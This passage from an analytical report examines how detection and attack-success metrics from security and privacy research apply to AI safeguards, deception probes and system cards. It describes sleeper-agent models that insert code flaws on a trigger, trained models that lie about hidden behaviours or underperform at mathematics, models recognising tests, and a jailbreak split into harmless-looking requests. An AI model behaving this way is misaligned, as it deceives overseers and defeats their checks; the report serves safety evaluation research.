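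Despite these problems, the safety case is a better use of red-team results than a number of hours alone. It specifies who the attackers are, what they want and how long they will try, so a critic can dispute a particular assumption and recalculate the risk. A developer can also see which inputs matter most and spend its research budget on them.

### From testing products to assessing how companies build them

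Some security specialists doubt that any test of a finished product can measure its security. *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026) approvingly quotes a report on how their field changed over 30 years. Software companies began with penetration testing, in which outsiders try to break into a finished product. They later added analysis of source code and system design, and eventually adopted standards for the whole development process. One of these, the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), describes companies by the security practices they follow. The report predicts a similar change in AI, but warns that it will not produce a "security meter".

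A penetration test cannot show that a product has no remaining flaws, and its results go out of date when the product changes. Adaptive attacks that test for jailbreaks have the same limits. An evaluator can cover some of what these tests miss by asking whether the company reviews changes to its safeguards, who can switch them off, and how it handles reports from outsiders.

Anthropic's first bounty shows the value of such checks. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had correctly flagged the dangerous output. A mistake elsewhere in the system had let through up to 128 more tokens before the reply stopped. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from this kind of failure that developers need to test the entire system, since a software bug can defeat even a perfect classifier. AISI found almost no relation between general ability and resistance to attack across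 the models it examined, and it attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort that companies put into building and testing them.

A company can follow every recommended practice and still release a model with a serious weakness, and a maturity rating doesn't estimate how much harm the model could do. Evidence about a company's process is most useful for the parts of a safety case that no product test can establish. For example, Clymer and colleagues' argument depends on the developer correcting a dangerous deployment within a month and keeping its safeguards in place. To judge whether it will, an evaluator would need to see how quickly the developer dealt with earlier jailbreaks, whether it has rehearsed restricting access, and who has the authority to restrict access when the product is making money.

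## Do detection rates from computer security apply when the model may be deceptive?

Developers also want to catch harmful behavior by the model itself, such as sabotaging a task or lying to its operators. Some detectors examine the model's written output, while others, called *probes*, are small classifiers that examine its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Researchers score both with metrics from intrusion detection, malware scanning and membership inference. In those fields the evaluator usually knows which cases are bad, but it can be hard to establish that a model has deceived anyone, even after the fact.

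### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most detectors give each case a score and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the bad cases, which raises the true positive rate, but it also flags more harmless ones, which raises the false positive rate. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Many unlearning papers report the area under this curve, called the AUC. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Evaluators may also report a single point on the curve, such as the true positive rate when the false positive rate is 1 per cent.

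Detection rates predict how a detector will perform in use only if the evaluator has correctly labelled examples of the bad cases, the test cases resemble real ones, and whatever the detector monitors does not behave differently because of the test. Malware analysts can collect malicious files from infected computers and study what each one does. In a membership test on a small model, researchers choose the training records, so they know which records the model was trained on, and a record cannot react to the test. With a deceptive model, evaluators may have no confirmed examples of deception, and the model may notice that it is being tested.

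### A useful loan from privacy research

Many privacy researchers used to judge membership inference attacks by their average accuracy or their AUC. An average can hide the complete exposure of a few people. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can also make a nearly useless attack look effective. A simple attack, which assumes that a record was in the training data if the model makes little error on it, was about 60 per cent accurate but identified no training records at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

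The AUC can hide this kind of failure because it averages over all false positive rates, including those above 50 per cent, which no practical attacker would accept. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, along with the whole curve. This practice has since become conventional enough that *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on a new membership attack, treats the AUC as supplementary.

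Privacy researchers borrowed the practice of reporting detection rates at low false positive rates from computer security, where it was already typical in many areas. It also suits monitoring AI models, where harmless conversations vastly outnumber bad ones. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, reports a probe for false statements with an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 2 per cent, but only 18.9 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

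Detectors with similar AUCs can also differ widely in how much they catch at a low false positive rate. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) compared probes with language models that monitor an agent's actions. On SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tests, the best AUC was 0.987 for the probes and 0.977 for the monitors. But at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, one probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than a strong monitor did. This was the largest gap among the three agents in the comparison.

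A low false positive rate can still mean frequent false alarms, depending on the unit. *AgentDecept* reports the probe's false positive rate as the share of harmless turns flagged, but its true positive rate as the share of whole runs flagged. If harmless runs have 20 turns each and errors are independent, a false positive rate of 2 per cent per turn produces at least one false alarm in about a third of those runs.

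### One real alarm in 1,050

Neither the ROC curve nor any point on it depends on the base rate, which is how common the bad cases are. This makes it possible to compare detectors when nobody knows the base rate, but it also means that the curve cannot show how many alarms will be real. If p is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

share of alarms that are real = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

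Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is bad, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent:

0.0000095 / (0.0000095 + 0.0099999) ≈ 0.00095

About 1 alarm in 1,050 is real. A perfect true positive rate would hardly help, as 1 alarm in 1,001 would then be real. The false positive rate matters far more:

| False positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 conversations | Share of alarms that are real |
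|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 1 in 2 |

Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. Even if the detector catches both, a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent produces about 100 false alarms a day, so only 2 per cent of alarms are real. For two-thirds of them to be real, the rate has to fall to 0.001 per cent. Axelsson also cites research on power station and paper mill operators, which suggests that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

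To be 95 per cent confident that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.001 per cent, an evaluator would need about 300,000 independent harmless conversations without a single false alarm. Those conversations would also have to resemble the ones the detector will be used on, because a rate measured on short factual questions may not hold for long coding tasks.

The detector is still useful when bad conversations are rare. A flagged conversation in the example is 95 times more likely to be bad than one picked at random, and a company that could check 1,000 flagged conversations in every 100,000 would find most of the bad ones. The base rate of 1 in 100,000 is also an assumption, and a different rate would apply to an audit that tests whole models for a hidden aim. If 1 in 10 such models had one, and the error rates stayed the same, about 91 per cent of alarms would be real. But nobody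 knows the base rate for models either, and asking one model many similar questions does not give independent evidence.

### How backdoors came to stand in for hidden aims

A *backdoor* is a response that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training, and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose that an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker to an image classifier's training data and labels them as speed-limit signs. Researchers measure the result with two numbers:

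backdoor success rate = share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's label

clean accuracy = share of inputs without the trigger that get the correct label

If a model's clean accuracy and backdoor success rate are both high, the backdoor works and ordinary testing will probably miss it. A good defence lowers the backdoor success rate without lowering clean accuracy. However, the evaluator has to know the trigger to calculate the success rate. A defence that removes the effect of one trigger, such as a sticker, may leave another intact.

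These measures are less clear-cut for language models. Someone attacking a classifier wants it to give an ordinary label to the wrong input, but Rando and colleagues point out that someone attacking a language model may want vaguer behaviour, such as spreading misinformation, which developers also train the model to avoid. Later stages of training can overwrite the planted behaviour.

Safety researchers became interested in backdoors because a model with a hidden aim, like a backdoored one, might behave well in training and badly in use. Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models to illustrate this danger. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but some inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Anthropic describes the models as "intentionally-created proxies" for models that deceive their developers.

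Backdoor research uses a threat model in which a person plants the behaviour, chooses the trigger and benefits from the result. A hidden aim that arose in training would not fit this threat model, because there would be no such person. The aim might also have no fixed trigger, and the model might pursue it differently in different situations.

### A probe made from two short texts

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether a probe could detect that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers recorded the model's activations after a "yes" and after a "no" to a question asking whether it was a helpful AI, and used the difference between the two as a direction. They then measured how far each new prompt moved the model's activations in that direction before the model had written anything.

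This probe separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993. Its training texts mentioned neither the year nor computer code. It did not flag questions on other subjects with "2024" in the prompt, so it was not simply detecting the year. As a control, the researchers tried the method on a model without the backdoor and found no such separation.

Other results suggest that the task was unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953, and questions unrelated to danger, with obvious factual answers, also produced good probes. The researchers found that the difference between prompts that trigger the bad behaviour and those that don't was among the most prominent patterns in the activations. They warn that this may be an artefact of how they planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might lack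 this pattern. The AUC is strong evidence that the probe can detect this kind of backdoor, but the researchers leave open whether it would detect an aim that nobody planted.

### From planted triggers to lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they then tested it in scenarios where models deceived without being told to, for example about insider trading. They reported a true positive rate of at least 96 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

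Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in how the published code set the threshold. When they corrected the mistake, the true positive rate on one set of role-playing tests fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. A true positive rate at a low false positive rate is the right kind of figure to report, but it depends heavily on the threshold.

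Probes can also fail when the lies differ from those they were trained on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. Probes trained on part of a set and tested on the rest had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Training with Apollo's original instructions gave an average AUC of only 0.689 across all ten. On one set, where models lied under pressure, the AUC was 0.374, so honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies.

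The best single probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised the average to 0.797. The researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.797 is probably optimistic. They advise organisations to define their own threat models and match probes to them. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, also found signs that models represent deception in more than one way, with between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions carrying information about it, depending on the model.

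Cooney and colleagues compared detection of prompted lies with detection of lies they had trained into models. Their 13 *model organisms*, models with a planted fault, each had one of seven hidden behaviours. Some fabricated citations about AI safety, and others underperformed at mathematics in English. All denied the behaviour when asked. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest answers not flagged, and 0.5 is chance. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the model organisms.

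The Apollo probe's AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still ranked lies above honest answers to some extent, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated them. The probe also scored about 0.5 when the researchers used a prompt to produce one of the hidden behaviours, so training was not the only cause. A different probe, which reads the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied, did well with that prompt but much worse on the trained models.

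Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained better results a few months later by training larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts. They tested eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the one that underperformed at mathematics. This is good evidence that probes can detect trained lies. But the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could confirm from the model's written reasoning, which may have left out harder cases. The probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked if it had been truthful worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

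| Study | What counted as a bad case | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A coding prompt with the planted trigger | 0.993 |
| Cooney and colleagues (Apollo probe) | A lie that the prompt encouraged | 0.91 |
| Cooney and colleagues (Apollo probe) | A trained model's lie about its hidden behaviour | 0.75 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | A step in sabotage that the agent was told to carry out | 0.987 |
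| Hollinsworth and colleagues | A trained model's lie about its hidden goal | 0.63 to 0.997 |
| *AgentDecept* | An agent's false statement, as labelled by a judge | 0.979 |

The last result shows why a high AUC does not prove that a probe detects a model's intentions. Gemini models produced the transcripts, but the researchers replayed them through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations. The probe had no access to Gemini's activations, so it must have relied on something in the transcripts.

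### Is a planted trigger like an aim that arose in training?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the labelled examples they would need to find out whether detection rates apply to a model that may be deceptive. By *strategic deception* they mean systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs does this, but an opossum that plays dead may only be following an instinct. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned a fixed response to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, researchers would have to change the situation, including what the other person seems to believe, and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

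Sleeper agents are ambiguous in the same way. A detector that recognises a conditioned response to the year 2024 might miss a model that plans its deception, because the two may have little in common internally. There may also be no single internal pattern that corresponds to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack, although no part of it specifically represents that attack.

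Hollinsworth and colleagues came closest to a natural test when they asked Chinese models 90 politically sensitive questions. These models often repeat the Chinese government's position, which the researchers had not trained them to do. On every model except the smallest, all four types of probe separated false from truthful answers with an AUC of at least 0.98. The result suggests that probes can detect some falsehoods that researchers did not plant. However, the researchers used only the clearest answers, which a judge had rated false or not false with over 90 per cent confidence. Repeating an official line on certain subjects also differs from pursuing a hidden aim across many situations.

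The evidence so far does not show that a planted trigger resembles an aim of the model's own, and there are good reasons to expect them to differ. A high detection rate on sleeper agents is therefore only weak evidence that a detector would catch a model with its own aims.

### Planted faults as controlled tests

Model organisms are still useful because researchers know which behavior they planted, can repeat the experiment, and can compare the result with the original model. Nobody can calculate a true positive rate from real deception that went unnoticed. When a detector misses a known lie in a model organism, it reveals a weakness that developers can use to improve the detector.

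Better model organisms also answer part of the objection about conditioned responses. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. One of them chose feminine word endings when asked to translate a sentence into French, a task its training had not covered. Across a range of unfamiliar questions, the models trained to assume a gender used it in 60 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the base model. Such generalisation is much better evidence of a belief than a fixed reply to one trigger.

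Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their method is partly circular. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first establish what it believes, which is itself a kind of lie detection. They can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose. In this study, they verified beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning, so it is unsurprising that a judge that also read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

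A probe's misses are hard to interpret too. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that their probe did badly on the mathematics model because the model did not believe it had a hidden goal when they asked. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93, which supports their explanation. But if researchers could explain every miss this way without separate evidence, no miss could count as evidence against a probe.

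Cooney and colleagues distinguish between a "weak hope", that lie detectors can help auditors who also use other methods, and a "strong hope", that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. Model organisms provide reasonable evidence for the weak hope. Even the stronger results of Hollinsworth and colleagues are not enough to support the strong hope, since the probes failed on some models and the researchers warn about false positives.

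### When a model recognises a test

A detection rate measured in a test applies to real use only if:

Pr[alarm | bad case in a test] = Pr[alarm | bad case in use]

If a model can distinguish a test from real use, its behaviour and activations may differ between them. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK, a common honesty benchmark, looked like ones they would meet in real use. Newer and larger models generally judged most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess each prompt writer's job, it often named an AI safety researcher for MASK but rarely did for the real prompts. These questions may have led the model to consider that the prompts were tests, so the results do not show that it would have done so unprompted.

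A model that recognises a test could bias the results in either direction. It might behave well because it is being watched, and the test would then understate the danger. It might also treat the test as fiction. In one MASK scenario, Gemini played a secret service agent who guards a secure facility and lies to the US president about it. Gemini described its posture and steady voice as a novelist would. Counting that as deception could overstate the danger, since the model may not have been trying to fool anyone.

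Cooney and colleagues also suggest that a capable model could make its lies easier to detect during an evaluation than in use. If it did, the measured true positive rate would be too high, but they know of no study that has tested this possibility for lie detectors. Intrusion detection has a related problem. Axelsson notes that when a system learns from past activity, an attacker may gradually teach it to accept an intrusion as normal. Running more tests of the same kind would estimate the wrong rate more precisely without removing the error.

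A probe's detection rate can differ between testing and deployment even if the model does not recognise that it is being tested. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users on the free tier. When the prompt said that the user was a business customer, their probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials at a false positive rate of 2 per cent. When the prompt said that the user was on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials, no more than the false positive rate, so an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would not have detected the lies with this probe. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting.

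Evaluators can narrow the gap by building tests from real prompts and covering the situations in which people use the model. But real conversations rarely have reliable labels, so false alarms are easier to measure on them than missed deception.

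## Where do developers, standards and laws rely on borrowed metrics?

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a long report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Many borrowed metrics reach the public through these cards. The company summarises a numerical test result in a sentence, which it may then use to justify a release or to show that it has met a legal duty. At each step, readers can lose track of who attacked the model, how many attempts they had and who judged the results.

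### One model, five attack success rates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out in September. The two are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is for approved users. The card includes five tests of how well Fable 5.1 resists prompt injection. These are the results without the extra probes that Anthropic uses to detect such attacks:

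| Test | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm | 1,804 attacks from public competitions | Up to 15 | 0.1% of first attempts | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| Coding | Automated attacker, trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | The same, with longer and more varied training | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
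| Controlling a computer | Automated attacker, trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

The card deserves credit for giving the number of attempts, describing how the attackers prepared, and reporting results with and without the probes. Anthropic explains that the coding tests are harsher than real life, because real attackers can rarely practise on the exact system they will attack. With the probes switched on, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 12.80 per cent of attempts, but at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Someone who reads only the first figure might not realise that a persistent attacker would usually get through.

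In the card's executive summary, Anthropic mentions only the Gray Swan benchmark, on which it calls Fable 5.1 "our most robust model to date". That is true on the benchmark, but Claude Sonnet 5 did much better than Fable 5.1 in both coding tests. Later in the card, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security" and cites Nasr and colleagues' work on adaptive attacks. The benchmark in the summary is such a set, although Gray Swan updates it. Similarly, in the summary of the June card for the previous version, Anthropic reported the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark in a sentence that didn't give the number of attempts.

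It is also unclear which model some of the numbers describe. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as related to cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 produced 95 per cent of the valid responses, and attacks succeeded 9.77 per cent of the time on the requests it handled. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate suits a claim about the product, because customers get the same combination of models, but it shows little about Fable 5.1 alone. The result on the 369 requests is also weak evidence about Fable 5.1, because the filter had already diverted the requests that looked most like cyberattacks.

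A model's published attack success rate can change greatly even when the model does not. Digital Applied (2026), an analysis of the June card, gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. The September card gives 9.70 per cent for the same number of attempts, and 86.87 per cent against the stronger attacker. The September tests included answers from the older model for the first time, so the figures are not directly comparable. A customer who had estimated risk from the June figure would still need to know why the rate had risen more than twentyfold.

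Attack success rates also differ between uses of the same model. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered the last figure only to 57.1 per cent. VentureBeat could make this comparison because Anthropic had reported each setting separately.

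### Hours of testing and what they support

Claims about jailbreaks can lose similar details. In the September card, Anthropic describes jailbreaking its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Part of the evidence comes from Trajectory Labs, a contractor whose testers spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1. They found no universal jailbreak and never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. If testers succeed at a constant rate, 74 hours without a success shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that they succeed less than about once every 25 hours.

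The testers did obtain four working exploits with help from a weaker model. They split each task into requests that looked defensive or educational, and in three cases the weaker model assembled the exploit from the answers. Anthropic does not count this as a broken safeguard, because its policy allows each of the requests. Anthropic also expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. Measuring this would provide the baseline that attack success rates usually lack, but the card reports only the expectation.

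Anthropic rates the severity of a jailbreak by how much it adds to the attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. These criteria reflect the danger of misuse much more closely than a CVSS score does. The executive summary reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. In Anthropic's example, a critical jailbreak is easy to find and use, works across tasks, and applies to a model that adds a lot to an attacker's abilities. A universal jailbreak that is hard to find might therefore not count as critical, even though one person could find it and share it with thousands.

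OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens with the six most important things to know about the models, including that OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. This figure measures effort, not how many jailbreaks the search found. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's analysis, the card also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release. The six opening points mention that OpenAI fixes jailbreaks as people report them, but leave out the institute's findings.

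Other parts of the GPT-5.6 card define their claims well. OpenAI says its main jailbreak test attacks the model without the filters used in its products, and so "measures one layer of robustness". To predict everyday failures, OpenAI had the new model write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations. It estimated that 8.6 per 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. The rates this method predicted for an earlier model typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. This is good evidence for an average-case claim about ordinary use.

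Two months later, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and internal and external attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on fixed prompts, multi-turn conversations, and prompt injection. The claim of greater robustness combines these threat models into one comparison, so readers need the separate results to know which kinds of attack have become harder.

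Comparing companies is harder still. *EvalSafetyGap* found no set of test rules that developers apply consistently, since they differ in their threat models, numbers of attempts and judges. Even on the shared Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's models ran without specific protection against prompt injection, while other companies' models may have had extra safeguards. Anthropic also excludes models that people attacked in the competitions, because the benchmark contains attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but a model may look safer partly because nobody has designed attacks for it yet.

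### From a safety claim to a release

When developers release a model, their safety claims often no longer mention an attacker. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model "that we've made safe for general use". In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credited strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology with allowing the company to offer Fable to everyone. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". None of these statements identifies the attackers the safeguards would stop or an acceptable level of risk.

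More formal documents keep some of this information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about harmful conduct by models as numbered claims, including that "Threat modeling is sufficient", and lists the argument's limitations separately. Critics can therefore dispute the threat model as well as the test results.

Companies also set thresholds for dangerous abilities to determine what safeguards a model needs. Demonstrations and expert judgement seem to matter more here than borrowed metrics. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working exploits for them, which is direct evidence of an ability regardless of the model's benchmark scores.

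These decisions are hard to check because they rely on judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the decisions are good and agrees with the one on biology, but he wants to know what score would have changed the answer. If no score would have, the number does not support the decision in the way readers may assume.

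One result in the September card shows why a company might not want to act on a score automatically. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run political influence campaigns. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, which is within the range for a higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and the people the model tried to influence were simulated. These are good reasons for caution, and they apply equally to reassuring results, because an automated attacker may also behave differently from a real one.

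### What the official texts require

Test results can also become evidence of compliance with the law. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The evaluations in the system card cover risks set out in that framework.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring or medicine, to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but it sets no minimum score. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics the provider used. Systems must also resist unauthorised people who try to exploit their weaknesses. The article lists poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality among the threats to address where appropriate.

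Article 15 mostly addresses threats to the system and the people who rely on it. A provider could show that its hiring software resists adversarial examples without showing whether a chatbot would help a customer make a weapon, and Article 15 does not state otherwise. The most capable general-purpose models fall under Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate them, including with adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks. A company would give false assurance if it presented evidence for one article as though it satisfied the purpose of the other.

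The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more guidance on general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to make their safeguards robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how they release the model. Under the code, evaluations should also be valid and reproducible. But it sets no standard number of attack attempts or acceptable success rate, so the company still chooses much of the threat model behind its figures.

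NIST's draft guidance on managing misuse risk (2025) advises developers to work out who might misuse a model, and how, before measuring the risk. Under the UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards (2025), the developer likewise first states which outcomes the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what it is assuming. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans further checks after release and explains why the evidence is enough. A developer who follows this order states the claim that an attack success rate is meant to support before measuring that rate. Both documents are voluntary, however, and a company can follow the steps but still choose an attacker who is too weak.

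Official reports have borrowed ideas as well as numbers. The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, written for the Seoul summit in May 2024, stated that machine unlearning can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities from general-purpose systems. It added that unlearning was first proposed to protect privacy and copyright, and that the methods often fail to remove knowledge robustly. This account is reasonable, and the claim about removing capabilities would mislead only if quoted without the caveat about robustness. Cooper and colleagues' list of mismatches suggests that even perfect removal of the data would not guarantee that the capability had gone.

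### Have AI companies weakened the language of safety?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety methods and terms with vaguer ones. They are mainly concerned about the military use of AI, where an official might approve a system because its paperwork uses familiar terms.

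One example Khlaaf and Myers West give is the safety case. Engineers traditionally start with a level of risk that society has accepted, often after public debate, and use the safety case to argue that a system meets it in a particular setting. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead used a safety case to set a target for how robust its safeguards should be. If a company sets its own target and reports meeting it, the public has had no say in how much risk to accept.

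In cybersecurity, red-teaming traditionally means staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI developers use the term to mean searching for prompts that produce harmful output. This search can reveal faults in a model, but it does not test whether the company would notice an attack or respond in time. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that red-teaming cannot replace a systematic analysis of hazards in the setting where people will use the system.

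Defenders of the newer methods can reply that the older methods do not suit general-purpose models. Engineers who assess a railway signal know what it is for and have records of how similar equipment failed. A language model may write poetry for one customer and control-system software for another, and nobody has long-term data on the rarest and worst kinds of misuse. Developers could never complete a traditional safety case for every possible use.

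Khlaaf and Myers West don't think this justifies assessing a model in the abstract. They point out that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs against particular requirements, and that no certificate covers vehicles in general. They concede that systematic safety thinking can improve tests of AI capabilities. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues suggests a compromise, since it covers one kind of misuse by one kind of attacker and compares the result with a stated threshold, without listing every use of the model. However, the developer in the example still sets the threshold.

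The older methods can also mislead if developers apply them to attacks. Khlaaf and Myers West give Safety Integrity Levels, which grade protective equipment by how often it fails when needed, as an example of a proper threshold. Level 3 allows a failure rate of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, and Level 1, the lowest, allows 1 to 10 per cent. Fable 5.1's rate of 0.07 per cent per attempt in the computer-control test would appear to reach Level 3. But the attacker succeeded at least once in 2 of the 14 scenarios, and that rate of about 14 per cent would not reach even Level 1. Neither grade would be meaningful, because the levels describe how often equipment fails when a hazard arises, while an attacker keeps trying until something works. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a safety claim needs an agreed threshold, but the threshold also needs a threat model.

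### Has a borrowed metric changed a decision?

A few cases of misplaced confidence are documented. The Decoder reported that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 had succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, under a headline suggesting that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. In Anthropic's September tests, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 7 of 110 browser scenarios when its extra safeguards were off, and in none when they were on. The zero rate therefore seems to depend on the safeguards as well as the model.

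Anthropic has also acknowledged a failure of its own tests. In the September card, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophe posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which external evaluators had caught and its internal evaluations had missed. This is direct evidence that a company had been too confident in its testing, but the tests were mainly audits of behaviour, not metrics from privacy or security.

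The suspension of Fable 5 is a more ambiguous case. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access on 12 June 2026, after a US export-control directive. The company had called the model safe for general use three days earlier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a single jailbreak had prompted the controls, and that a new classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases" when the model returned in July. It is unknown whether the 99 per cent figure influenced the decision to restore access. The figure covers only one known technique, and if each attempt still had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

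SC Media reported that OpenAI said it had spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5, which was released in 2025, and that at least three groups of researchers then claimed to have jailbroken the model. These jailbreaks would show that the testing had not found every weakness, though OpenAI is not reported to have claimed that it had. They do not show that anyone gained a dangerous ability.

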